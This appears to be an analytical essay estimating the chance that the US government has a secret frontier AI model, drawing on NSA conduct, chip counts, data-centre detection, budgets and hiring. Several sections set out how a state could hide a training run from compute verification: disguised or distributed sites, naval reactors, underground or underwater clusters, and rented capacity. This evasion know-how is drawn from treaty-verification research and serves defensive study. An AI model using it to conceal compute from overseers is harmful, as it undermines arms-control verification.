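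The government's purchases of commercial models could be cover for a better secret model, but the chance of that seems to be 5% at most. The Pentagon could have created the same cover by quietly buying from OpenAI and Google, without a lawsuit or disruption during a war. Cover also works only if the adversary sees it, and the NSA's use of Mythos came out through anonymous sources, though officials could have planted those leaks. Even if they did, bringing a company's engineers into the agency would make a secret model harder to hide.

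**The agency may want both a secret model and commercial ones.** Two models can find different flaws, and the NSA has to test commercial models because adversaries may use them. That would explain why Kosiba wants all the models and why Cyber Command is interested in Chinese ones. This explanation works better if the secret model is only as good as Mythos, which would be enough for version 1. It doesn't explain the alarm very well, because an agency with an equally good model would be losing only a useful second tool, but officials do exaggerate when they want to keep a tool. A probability of about 25% seems fair for this explanation.

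If any of these replies is right, the NSA's conduct is equally likely with or without a secret model, and the ratio is 1. Let *p* be the probability that at least one is right, assuming a secret model exists. The overall ratio is then

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.1.

The table adds the replies one at a time and treats them as separate possibilities, so their probabilities simply add up.

| Replies included | *p* | Likelihood ratio | Chance of version 1, starting from 5% |
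|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| Buyers not cleared | 30% | 0.37 | 1.9% |
| Also purchases as cover | 35% | 0.42 | 2.1% |
| Also wanting both | 60% | 0.64 | 3.3% |

The percentages are judgments, and a reader may reasonably choose others. The final figure is 2.4% if *p* is 40% and 4.1% if *p* is 80%. For the ordinary purchases, where *p* might be 95%, the estimate stays close to 5%. So officials' conduct counts against version 1, but much less than it first appears to.

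This evidence also overlaps with the Pentagon leaders' alarm at depending on one supplier and their wish for briefings on upcoming models. All of it comes from officials acting as though the companies are ahead, and many of those officials might be equally unaware of a secret programme. Multiplying a separate ratio for each piece of evidence would count the same fact several times. The NSA's conduct is also weak evidence against a project that has started but hasn't yet produced a good model, because the agency would need Mythos in the meantime.

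## Whether the computing could be hidden

Officials who want commercial models may not know about a better secret one. Looking for the chips and electricity is a more direct test, because it doesn't depend on who has a clearance. A government that had built a rival to the best public models (version 1) would have had to get chips from a factory, put them in a building and supply them with power for months.

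### How many chips a secret run would need

The 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example is no longer especially large. By September 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, had published estimates of training runs of up to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An H100 can in theory do 0.989 × 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format that is common in training. If it achieves 40% of that speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it completes

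0.4 × 0.989 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.42 × 10^21 FLOP.

The number of chips needed is therefore

5 × 10^26 / (3.42 × 10^21) ≈ 146,000.

Each H100 in a working data centre requires about 1.3 kilowatts, roughly half for the chip itself and the rest for servers, networking and cooling. The cluster would draw about 190 megawatts. A hypothetical run ten times larger, at 5 × 10^27 FLOP, would need about 1.5 million H100s and 1,900 megawatts.

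A rival to the public frontier of late 2026 probably needs something between these two sizes. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the computing used in the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year, though data on closed models are thin after early 2025. If that growth continued from September 2025, the largest runs would reach about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, equivalent to nearly 900,000 H100s running for 100 days, and 5 × 10^27 FLOP in the first half of 2027.

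Each row of the table below changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Change | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 146,000 H100s, 190 MW | 1.46 million H100s, 1,900 MW |
| 200 days instead of 100 | 73,000, 95 MW | 730,000, 950 MW |
| Chips achieve 30% of their theoretical speed | 195,000, 250 MW | 1.95 million, 2,500 MW |
| Chips achieve 50% | 117,000, 150 MW | 1.17 million, 1,500 MW |
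| 8-bit numbers, at twice the speed | 73,000, 95 MW | 730,000, 950 MW |
| Training methods three times as efficient | 49,000, 63 MW | 490,000, 630 MW |
| Many sites, at a cost of 30% more chips | 190,000, 250 MW | 1.9 million, 2,500 MW |

The 8-bit row is optimistic because a developer may not be able to do all the training in this less precise format. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's 8-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second, twice the 16-bit figure.

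*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. This helps a secret project match an old model but not keep up with the companies, because they use the same improvements to train better models. The project gains only if its methods are better than theirs. The hundredfold improvement imagined earlier would cut the 5 × 10^26 run to about 1,500 chips and 2 megawatts.

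All these figures cover a single final training run. A frontier developer also needs chips for experiments, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes took most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A secret team could skip some experiments by copying published work, but 146,000 chips is still closer to a minimum than a comfortable supply. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, around half of them for research and training.

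### Whether enough chips are missing

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper on enforcing AI treaties, used Epoch's data to put a rough limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Chinese buyers had another 1.12 million, and smaller known companies and unknown owners had 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten thought further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unexplained.

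The paper gives its figures in chips, but the unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the Chinese share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5%, which is consistent with the paper's 1.12 million out of 20.2 million (5.5%). Epoch's total for all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 is also about 20 million H100-equivalents.

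A remainder of a million H100-equivalents could support nearly seven 5 × 10^26 runs at once. The 5 × 10^27 run needs about 1.5 million on the original assumptions, so even if one secret owner had the entire million, the run would take almost five months instead of 100 days. The chip count therefore leaves plenty of room for a secret counterpart to a 2025 model, but much less for a secret rival to the models of 2027.

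The remainder is a weak limit, though, because it comes from subtracting one estimate from another. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says the true figures could plausibly be about 1.5 times higher or lower than most of its estimates. Even a 5% undercount of the world total would mean another million chips. Epoch also leaves out some chip designers, including the smaller in-house programmes at Meta and Microsoft.

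Epoch estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million chips it counted were running at the end of 2025, because companies need weeks or months to install them. If the same proportion applies to the unexplained million, 600,000 to 800,000 of those were available for training.

The world's stock of AI computing has grown a lot since then. It tripled in 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch expected similar growth for the year. If the stock tripled again and the unexplained share stayed at about 5%, the remainder would be around three million by the end of 2026, enough for two runs of 5 × 10^27. This is an extrapolation, but it shows why a limit based on 2025 data gets weaker as the stock grows.

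Most of the unexplained chips probably have ordinary owners. Epoch AI says the owners outside its main categories include dozens of small cloud providers, businesses that want their own machines, projects that foreign governments support, and research bodies such as the American national laboratories. A secret government project would have to hold a seventh of the million unexplained chips to complete even the smaller run in 100 days.

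A government would also have trouble making its own chips in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one company makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. They consider a covert factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore says that even classified programmes have probably bought chips through traceable channels.

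Chips aren't automatically traced. Epoch cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. A state that buys chips legally, perhaps through a contractor, would be able to hide its purchases more easily. But researchers noticed the smuggling and estimated its size, so avoiding official channels doesn't guarantee secrecy.

### How researchers find a data centre

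Epoch usually begins with news reports, company documents and existing databases, then looks for the site's exact location. When it can't find the site in published satellite images, it uses AI tools to search text sources, and often gets the address from a planning or building permit. It then follows construction through low-resolution images, which show when builders clear the land, and sharper ones, which show roofs, cooling equipment, backup generators and the substation that connects the site to the grid.

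The cooling equipment reveals the most, because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Epoch AI estimates how much power a site can use from the size and number of its cooling units, then estimates its computing capacity from the power. Epoch can sometimes also tell whether a building is running. In *CoreWeave Chester VA*, its analysts judged that one building of a Virginia data centre was running because the moving fans on the cooling towers left coloured marks in the image. The site has computing capacity equivalent to 88,000 H100s, with 82 megawatts of power for its computing equipment.

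An unconcealed cluster of 146,000 chips would be easy to detect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* likens the power use of a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips to a small city's. Public satellite images already show the power lines serving aluminium smelters and desalination plants with similar needs, and probably no large data centre currently gets its power through buried lines. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes infrared cameras, which detect heat, as particularly promising for finding concealed sites.

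Epoch's survey is far from complete, however, so a site's absence from its map is poor evidence that the site doesn't exist. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the survey had located sites with 15% of the world's AI chips, or about three million H100-equivalents. Most of the other 85% belongs to known companies and isn't secret, but Epoch hasn't mapped the buildings that hold it because the survey concentrates on the largest sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report, rumour or database, and that many small sites, each under 100 megawatts, could together hold a significant amount of computing.

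A more systematic search might do better. Joshua Clymer, a researcher, wrote software that classifies buildings in satellite images as data centres or something else. In his test, which Koopmanschap and Barten describe, it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Four sites are too few to establish a sharp cut-off. Software that recognised half of all small data centres would still miss four out of four about 6% of the time. The perfect score on the large sites is also limited evidence. If there were 20 of them, for example, a perfect score would not be very surprising even if the true miss rate were as high as 14%. The score also doesn't show how many factories and warehouses the software would mistake for data centres in a search of a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the 10-megawatt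 figure with caution because it rests on a single analysis.

Detection should get harder at around that size, because cooling towers and large water-cooled machines are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt data centre fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and very few other buildings that small have a cooling tower. Below that size, data centres use the same cooling equipment as many other buildings. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's round figure of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, which is lower than the 1.3 kilowatts in the calculation above.

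| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling | Data centres of at least this power worldwide, as estimated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled machines | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Monitoring electricity use has the same weakness. A site with 100 H100-equivalents uses about as much power as a medium-sized business, and there are millions of such businesses.

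### What deliberate concealment changes

Nobody had disguised the data centres in Clymer's test. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state hides its sites, nobody can fully rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Finishing the 5 × 10^26 run in 100 days takes more than 100,000, but a government willing to spend 200 days could do it with 73,000.

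The simplest method is to put the chips in a building that normally needs a lot of cooling. A cooling tower is suspicious on a building of 2,000 square metres, but 43% of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one. A state could install a small data centre inside a large factory and run the factory as cover, so that workers and equipment deliveries wouldn't attract attention. On a military base, the public can't get close, and the usual local permits may not exist.

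The state would still need power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that it could use the kind of reactor that powers American warships and submarines. The US Navy has at least 100 of them, and each can produce from tens of megawatts to the low hundreds. Setting up hundreds of megawatts in secret would be hard, but the report considers it feasible for a state. Using these reactors would avoid the need for new transmission lines, but the site would still give off heat.

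A government could also divide the run among many sites. Google has already trained Gemini models across several data centres, although the sites need fast connections to exchange updates to the model. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a state with enough chips could probably hide every one of its clusters if each had 5,000 H100s and drew about 6 megawatts. At that size, the 5 × 10^26 run would need 29 sites, or 38 if splitting it up required 30% more chips. With the same 30% increase, the 5 × 10^27 run would need about 380.

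Each extra site raises the chance of discovery. If outsiders had a 5% chance of finding any given site, and the chances were independent, they would have an 86% chance of finding at least one of 38. But they might not learn much from finding one, because a 6-megawatt building full of servers looks like hundreds of other data centres, and nothing on the outside shows that it is being used with 37 others to work on a secret model.

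Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that researchers have barely studied active concealment. Intelligence agencies may have detection methods that don't appear in public research. Both points make it hard to give a firm limit on how much computing could be hidden.

### Underground and underwater sites

A mine or an excavated cavern would hide the chips from cameras while leaving them accessible to engineers. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) describes this as a much easier way to hide a large cluster than putting it in the sea. The builders could disguise the digging as mining or civil engineering and generate power on the site. They would still have to release 190 megawatts of heat for the smaller run, through vents, cooling towers or a river, and infrared cameras might detect it.

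Underwater data centres exist, but they are small. Microsoft kept a sealed capsule of 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. Less than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, probably because the capsule was filled with dry nitrogen and had no people inside to jostle the equipment. But it used only 240 kilowatts and contained no GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. Microsoft ended the project in 2024.

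Teague and colleagues calculated that a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw 150 to 200 megawatts and fill 75 to 100 capsules, each much more powerful than any that outsiders have verified. Supplying the electricity would be straightforward, because undersea power cables already carry far larger loads. Seawater would provide the cooling.

Maintenance would be the main problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 146,000 would be interrupted about every 20 minutes. Not every interruption needs a repair, but engineers often have to unplug and reseat a network part or clean a fibre connection by hand. To do that in a sealed capsule, they would have to bring the whole capsule to the surface. A state could install a lot of spare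 equipment instead, at great cost and with long delays.

Once running, such a site might be very hard to find. In most coastal waters the current would carry the heat away. Teague and colleagues estimate that a current of 0.17 metres a second is enough to keep the warming at the surface below 0.3°C, which is within normal variation. The transformers would hum, but ships, pumping stations and wind farms make similar sounds. A listening buoy would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to pick up the hum, which would usually put it inside the state's own territorial waters, as these extend about 22 kilometres from the coast.

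Construction would be easier to spot. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables a large cluster needs. These ships normally broadcast their positions. The capsules would probably come from one of the few shipyards that can build submarine hulls, and satellites can monitor those yards. For most governments, a disguised warehouse would be cheaper, faster to build and easier to repair.

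### Hidden use of a known data centre

A government could hide AI work inside a data centre that others already know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, treats this as a separate problem from hidden data centres. To show that nobody is secretly using AI chips on a large scale, an inspector has to establish both that there are no hidden data centres and that somebody has accounted for all the work in the known ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a mixture of the two problems, in which a state hides chips in an ordinary server room or in a secret room at a data centre it has openly declared.

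This is the largest gap in the physical evidence. At the end of 2025, the five AI developers with the most computing probably used less than half of the world's working total. The rest served other cloud customers, smaller AI companies, advertising and recommendation systems, and other uses. The 5 × 10^26 run would take up only about 1% of the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, and the 5 × 10^27 run would take up only 9% to 12%.

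Some single sites are big enough for the smaller run. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google data centre in Nebraska has the equivalent of 199,000 H100s and 237 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. Although outsiders know a great deal about the building, they can only guess who uses it. Epoch lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative. Nothing suggests that Google has hosted a secret government run there.

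A site can also change users without looking any different. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to its competitor Anthropic. The site has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, twice as many as the 5 × 10^26 run needs. The public knows about the deal because the companies and journalists discussed it. Satellite images of the cooling equipment could not have revealed it.

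Estimates of who uses the chips are too uncertain to expose a secret customer. Epoch's range for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 runs from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The difference, about 1.5 million, is as much as the entire 5 × 10^27 run would need. Epoch's ownership figures wouldn't reveal a secret customer either, because they count rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. An intelligence agency that rented chips from Microsoft would appear only as part of Microsoft's total. The companies already run data centres for classified work, so a secret customer wouldn't be unusual.

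How far the lack of physical evidence should lower the probability of version 1 depends mainly on how likely this route is. Suppose there is a secret model. Suppose its makers built a dedicated site with probability 40%, and that outsiders would by now have found the site and recognised its purpose with probability 60%. Otherwise the makers used a known data centre, where the chance of discovery from physical evidence is perhaps 5%. The overall chance of discovery is

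0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.27.

The likelihood ratio for finding nothing is then 0.73, and the 5% starting estimate falls to 3.7%. The estimate falls to 2.6% if the chance of a dedicated site is 80%, and to 4.2% if that chance is 20%. These inputs are guesses, and they leave out the chance that somebody involved would reveal the project. But satellite images and chip counts alone would not give a much stronger result without very confident assumptions.

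### Records that could narrow the gap

Sales records from chip makers and distributors would show who bought the chips now missing from the public data. A register of where each chip went would show whether it reached the declared site, but neither source would show who was using it.

To rule out a secret run, an investigator would need the cloud companies' customer contracts and logs of which jobs ran on which chips. Baker and colleagues describe a way to check such logs, which they call compute accounting. The data centre's operator declares its jobs, and inspectors check that these add up to the total work the chips could have done. Power meters and other sensors provide an independent estimate of that total. If the declared jobs are genuine and account for enough of it, the chips had too little capacity left for a secret run.

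It is easier to rule out a hidden training run in one building than across a whole company. The 5 × 10^26 run uses 146,000 H100s for 2,400 hours, or about 350 million chip-hours. The Omaha site has about 480 million chip-hours available over the same 100 days. If Google could show that more than about a quarter of those went to other work, the whole run could not have taken place there. But Google had roughly four million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025, which provide 9.6 billion chip-hours in 100 days. It would have to show that more than 96% of those hours went to other work to rule out a run spread across all its chips.

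The public has almost none of these records. Cloud companies treat customer logs as confidential, and a classified contract would add legal secrecy. Baker and colleagues also propose whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, which need no new technology. How well these work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

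## Whether the money and the people could be hidden

The US government could probably hide the cost of one large training run, which would be a few percent of its intelligence budget. A programme that kept up with AI companies year after year would be much harder to hide, because it would need tens of billions of dollars and probably thousands of skilled people.

### The disclosed intelligence budgets

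The United States publishes one total for each of its two intelligence programmes. The National Intelligence Program pays for the CIA, the NSA and other agencies that serve national policymakers. The Military Intelligence Program pays for intelligence that supports military operations. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* and *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*.

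| Fiscal year | National | Military | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 71.7 | 27.9 | 99.6 |
| 2024 | 76.5 | 29.8 | 106.3 |
| 2025 | 73.3 | 27.8 | 101.1 |
| 2026 | 78.1 | 30.9 | 109.0 |
| 2027 (request) | 81.9 | 50.0 | 131.9 |

A project costing two or three billion dollars a year wouldn't stand out in these totals, which often rise or fall by more than that. The Pentagon wants 62% more for military intelligence in 2027 and has said only that the figure reflects the secretary's priorities. The extra $19 billion could include money for a secret model, but drones or satellites would explain the increase just as well. Fiscal 2027 began in October 2026, so this money can't have paid for a model that existed before then.

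UA.News' *Pentagon announces US military intelligence budget of $30.9 billion* notes that the military programme's total leaves out some drones and other equipment whose main purpose isn't gathering intelligence.

### Where secret spending sits in the budget

Since 2007 the law has required the Director of National Intelligence to publish the total that Congress provides for the National Intelligence Program. *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026), from the director's office, rules out disclosing any other classified figure. The details go into classified annexes, such as the one to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Senate Report 119-51*.

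Much of the intelligence money passes through the Pentagon's budget. The Air Force's requests in recent years have included more than $40 billion a year that it doesn't control and passes on to other agencies. Other secret programmes have a published budget but no description. For fiscal 2026, senators offered $800 million to an unnamed "high-priority classified program", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Senate's $852 Billion Defense Budget Saves Wedgetail, Keeps Space Force Flat*. Officials can also put money under a dull name, as the Army did during the Second World War when it paid for part of the atomic bomb from an account called "Expediting Production".

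Secret budgets can escape oversight. In the mid-1990s, investigators found that the NRO, the US spy-satellite agency, had built up nearly $4 billion (roughly $8 billion today) in unspent money without its overseers realising.

The Pentagon has now failed nine audits, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). These failures don't show that money went to hidden programmes, though people sometimes cite them as evidence, because an organisation fails an audit when its records can't support its accounts. A clean audit wouldn't rule out hidden programmes either, because since 2018 federal accounting rules have let agencies alter their public accounts to protect classified spending.

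### What a hidden cluster would cost

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the hardware in xAI's Colossus cost about $7 billion when it had 200,000 chips, or $35,000 a chip. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield put the average cost of an American data centre, without its computers, at $11.7 million a megawatt in 2025. At 1.3 kilowatts per H100, the data centre adds about $15,000 a chip, for a total of about $50,000.

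Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt data centre cost $50 billion to $60 billion. Such a centre would hold newer chips that do more work per watt, so the cost per H100-equivalent is about the same.

The table compares the prices of the two clusters from the earlier chip calculation with the fiscal 2026 intelligence total of $109 billion. The last row uses the $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.

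| | 146,000 H100-equivalents | 1.46 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $7.3 billion | $73 billion |
| Share of the intelligence total, if paid in one year | 7% | 67% |
| Yearly share, if spread over four years | 1.7% | 17% |
| Share of the four companies' planned 2026 investment | 1% | 10% |

The smaller cluster is affordable. Spread over four years, it would cost about $1.8 billion a year, plus perhaps $130 million in electricity for each year of continuous use. The larger one would take a sixth of all intelligence spending for four years, so other programmes would have to shrink. The money could come instead from the Pentagon's budget, which is almost ten times the intelligence total, but at $73 billion the cluster would be one of the most expensive weapons programmes in history.

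A government could avoid most of the cost by renting chips. The smaller run's 350 million chip-hours would cost $0.7 billion to $1.1 billion at $2 to $3 an hour, a typical price for an H100 in 2025. That is about 1% of the intelligence total. Secretly using a known data centre is therefore the hardest route to rule out with either budgets or satellite images.

A single training run wouldn't make a government program a lasting rival, though. At the same price, the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would cost about $85 billion, and the companies keep adding computing power. Amazon alone later raised its 2026 investment plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*. That is twice the disclosed intelligence budget, although some of Amazon's spending goes to warehouses and other things unrelated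 to AI.

### What the Pentagon asked for

For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, according to MeriTalk. Of that, $46 billion was for what the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) calls sovereign AI infrastructure. The department requested another $53.6 billion for drones and autonomy, including counter-drone defences. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure, $54.6 billion, for the office in charge of this work. That office had $225.9 million the year before.

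The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti used the budget documents to break down the $46 billion in *Пентагон запрашивает средства на создание единой ИИ-инфраструктуры*: $29.5 billion for supercomputers and AI chips, $12.3 billion for data centres, and $4.2 billion for equipment such as cables and encryption devices. The American press confirms two of these figures. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes plans for hardened data centres at several sites, all approved for highly classified work. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports that the $4.2 billion line received no money in the previous two years.

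$46 billion would buy about 920,000 H100-equivalents at $50,000 each, six times as many as the smaller run needs. The department also wants a "strategic training core", so it apparently plans to train models as well as run them, though the training could be fine-tuning. If the Pentagon ever gets that many chips, it will no longer need a separate budget line for a secret training run.

The request is mild evidence that no such stock exists yet, because the Pentagon describes its current chips as "fragmented, disconnected" clusters that different offices bought as they needed them. The officials who wrote this may not have known about a special access programme. An additional $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence" is almost entirely secret, but it would buy only about 48,000 H100-equivalents, a third of the number in the smaller cluster.

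The Pentagon may never get the $46 billion. It put the money in a $350 billion package that it hoped to pass through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reported that senators who control spending were already doubtful in June. In November the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said that the package was "not going to happen". A Senate bill would move almost $69 billion of the package into the ordinary budget, but Newsroom America lists the priorities as missile defence, drones and munitions, not AI computing.

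Even ordinary AI software was short of money. Lackey (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that an $87.6 billion emergency request in June had no dedicated funding for it. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no further detail. Lackey's employer sells planning software to the military and would benefit from a dedicated fund.

### The spy agencies' chip shortage

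The intelligence agencies seem to have been short of chips too. In May 2026, current and former officials told The New York Times that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for advanced chips. The story, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), says that the CIA, the NSA and others couldn't test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks because these needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. The agencies hadn't budgeted enough in earlier years for suitable data centres. Congress still had to approve the $9 billion, but the administration was moving $800 million from other uses to get some computing power sooner.

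At $50,000 each, $9 billion would buy 180,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the smaller cluster. If an agency already had a secret cluster of that size, it could have used the chips to run ChatGPT between training runs. It might have refused to do this to keep the cluster secret, or the chips might have been too old to run the new models. Still, a shortage that reached the White House is more likely if no agency had a large secret stock of chips.

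According to the story, the NSA was also keen to keep Anthropic's Mythos because the model could run on the previous generation of chips. The agency may have fought for Mythos partly because it couldn't run the main alternative. The shortage therefore overlaps heavily with the evidence from the NSA's conduct, and it should lower the probability of version 1 by less than it would on its own.

### How many people a frontier model takes

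OpenAI had 375 employees in January 2023, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman. It had already trained GPT-4 by then. The Chinese company DeepSeek credited about 200 people in its report on V3, Meta credited more than 500 for Llama 3, and Google credited more than 3,000 for Gemini 2.5. These lists aren't directly comparable, since some include people who tested the model or worked on products, and most leave out those who built the data centres.

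A few hundred good researchers and engineers could probably train one model near the frontier, but keeping up with the companies would probably take a few thousand. Construction workers, technicians, guards and managers might bring the total to 5,000 or more.

Some of the research needs very little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding that developers could have worked out about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100s. A few dozen people could do such work without attracting attention, though they couldn't test the results at scale.

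AI may also reduce the number of people a secret project needs. AI companies are trying to automate much of their own research, and the project could use their commercial models to write code and run experiments. But it would then depend on the companies it was supposed to outdo.

### Pay and recruitment

The main federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee, across a staff of roughly 4,000.

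A secret project could get around the federal pay limit by hiring through a contractor. The government normally reimburses a contractor for only about $670,000 of an employee's annual pay (the 2025 limit), but agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers. Paying 1,000 people $1.5 million each would cost $1.5 billion a year, about a fifth of the price of the smaller cluster. The government could afford these salaries, but if a contractor with no known product offered them to hundreds of people, others in the field would soon be talking about it.

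Citizenship is probably a bigger obstacle. A top-secret clearance normally requires it, and much of the American AI workforce comes from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 about 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. Many researchers from abroad have since become citizens, but foreign relatives can still complicate a clearance. The Manhattan Project relied heavily on refugee scientists who might be denied a clearance today.

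Open government recruitment has been modest. Tech Force, a federal programme, began in December 2025 with the aim of hiring about 1,000 technologists. Its director said it had hired roughly 200, according to a headline in PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. Tech Force recruits mostly early-career staff for ordinary agencies, so its difficulties are weak evidence about a secret project. Patriotic researchers might also accept lower pay for secret work, as many NSA mathematicians presumably do.

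### Whether anyone is missing

If hundreds of leading researchers had joined a secret project, they would have had to leave other jobs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of people matter to frontier development, depending on who is counted. If the total were 30,000, a secret group of 500 would be 1.7% of the field, too small a share to detect when the total is so uncertain. A group of 5,000 would be 17% and much harder to miss.

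Employees of AI companies also change jobs often. The venture-capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that OpenAI had kept 67% of the employees it had hired over the previous two years, and Anthropic 80%. A company of 4,000 would normally lose hundreds of people in two years. Most people who leave go to a competitor, a start-up or a university, but a few whose new jobs were only vaguely described wouldn't look unusual.

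Aggregate data are more useful if the project needed people from the very top of the field. Suppose 5,000 people at the leading companies have direct experience of training frontier models. If the project hired 500 of them, the companies would lose a tenth of these staff and would notice, even if they didn't know where the people had gone. No published data show such a loss, and the companies have grown quickly while competing fiercely for the same staff.

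A government could also use people whose work was never public. The NSA has long employed many mathematicians and computer scientists who don't publish, and it could retrain some of them. They would lack experience with the largest training runs, which is hard to get outside the companies, but a few experienced recruits could teach them. The absence of a visible gap among known researchers is therefore moderate evidence against a secret team of thousands drawn from the companies, but hardly any evidence against a team of a few hundred people whom an agency already employed.

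### What Flerov noticed

In early 1942 Georgy Flerov was a young Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant. Two years earlier, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves, and a short account had appeared in the American journal *Physical Review*. When his unit was stationed near the university library in Voronezh, he went there to see how foreign physicists had responded.

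He found no response, and noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. They were unlikely to have all lost interest in one of the most exciting subjects in physics, so he concluded that the work had become secret. In April he wrote to Stalin, urging the Soviet Union to start work on a bomb.

Flerov was right, although he couldn't tell from the silence how far the Americans had got. Physicists in the United States began withholding papers in 1940 because they feared helping Germany, about two years before the Army took charge of building a bomb. If the government had decided that a bomb was impractical, the journals might have looked much the same.

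His inference worked because physicists normally had strong reasons to publish. Suppose the chance of such a silence was 90% if the work was secret and 5% if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, so the silence would be strong evidence of secret work.

AI companies now have commercial reasons to withhold details of their research. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months. If the chance that companies would withhold such details today is 95% with a secret state project and 90% without one, then the missing details raise the odds of such a project by only about 6%. They are therefore almost no evidence of government secrecy.

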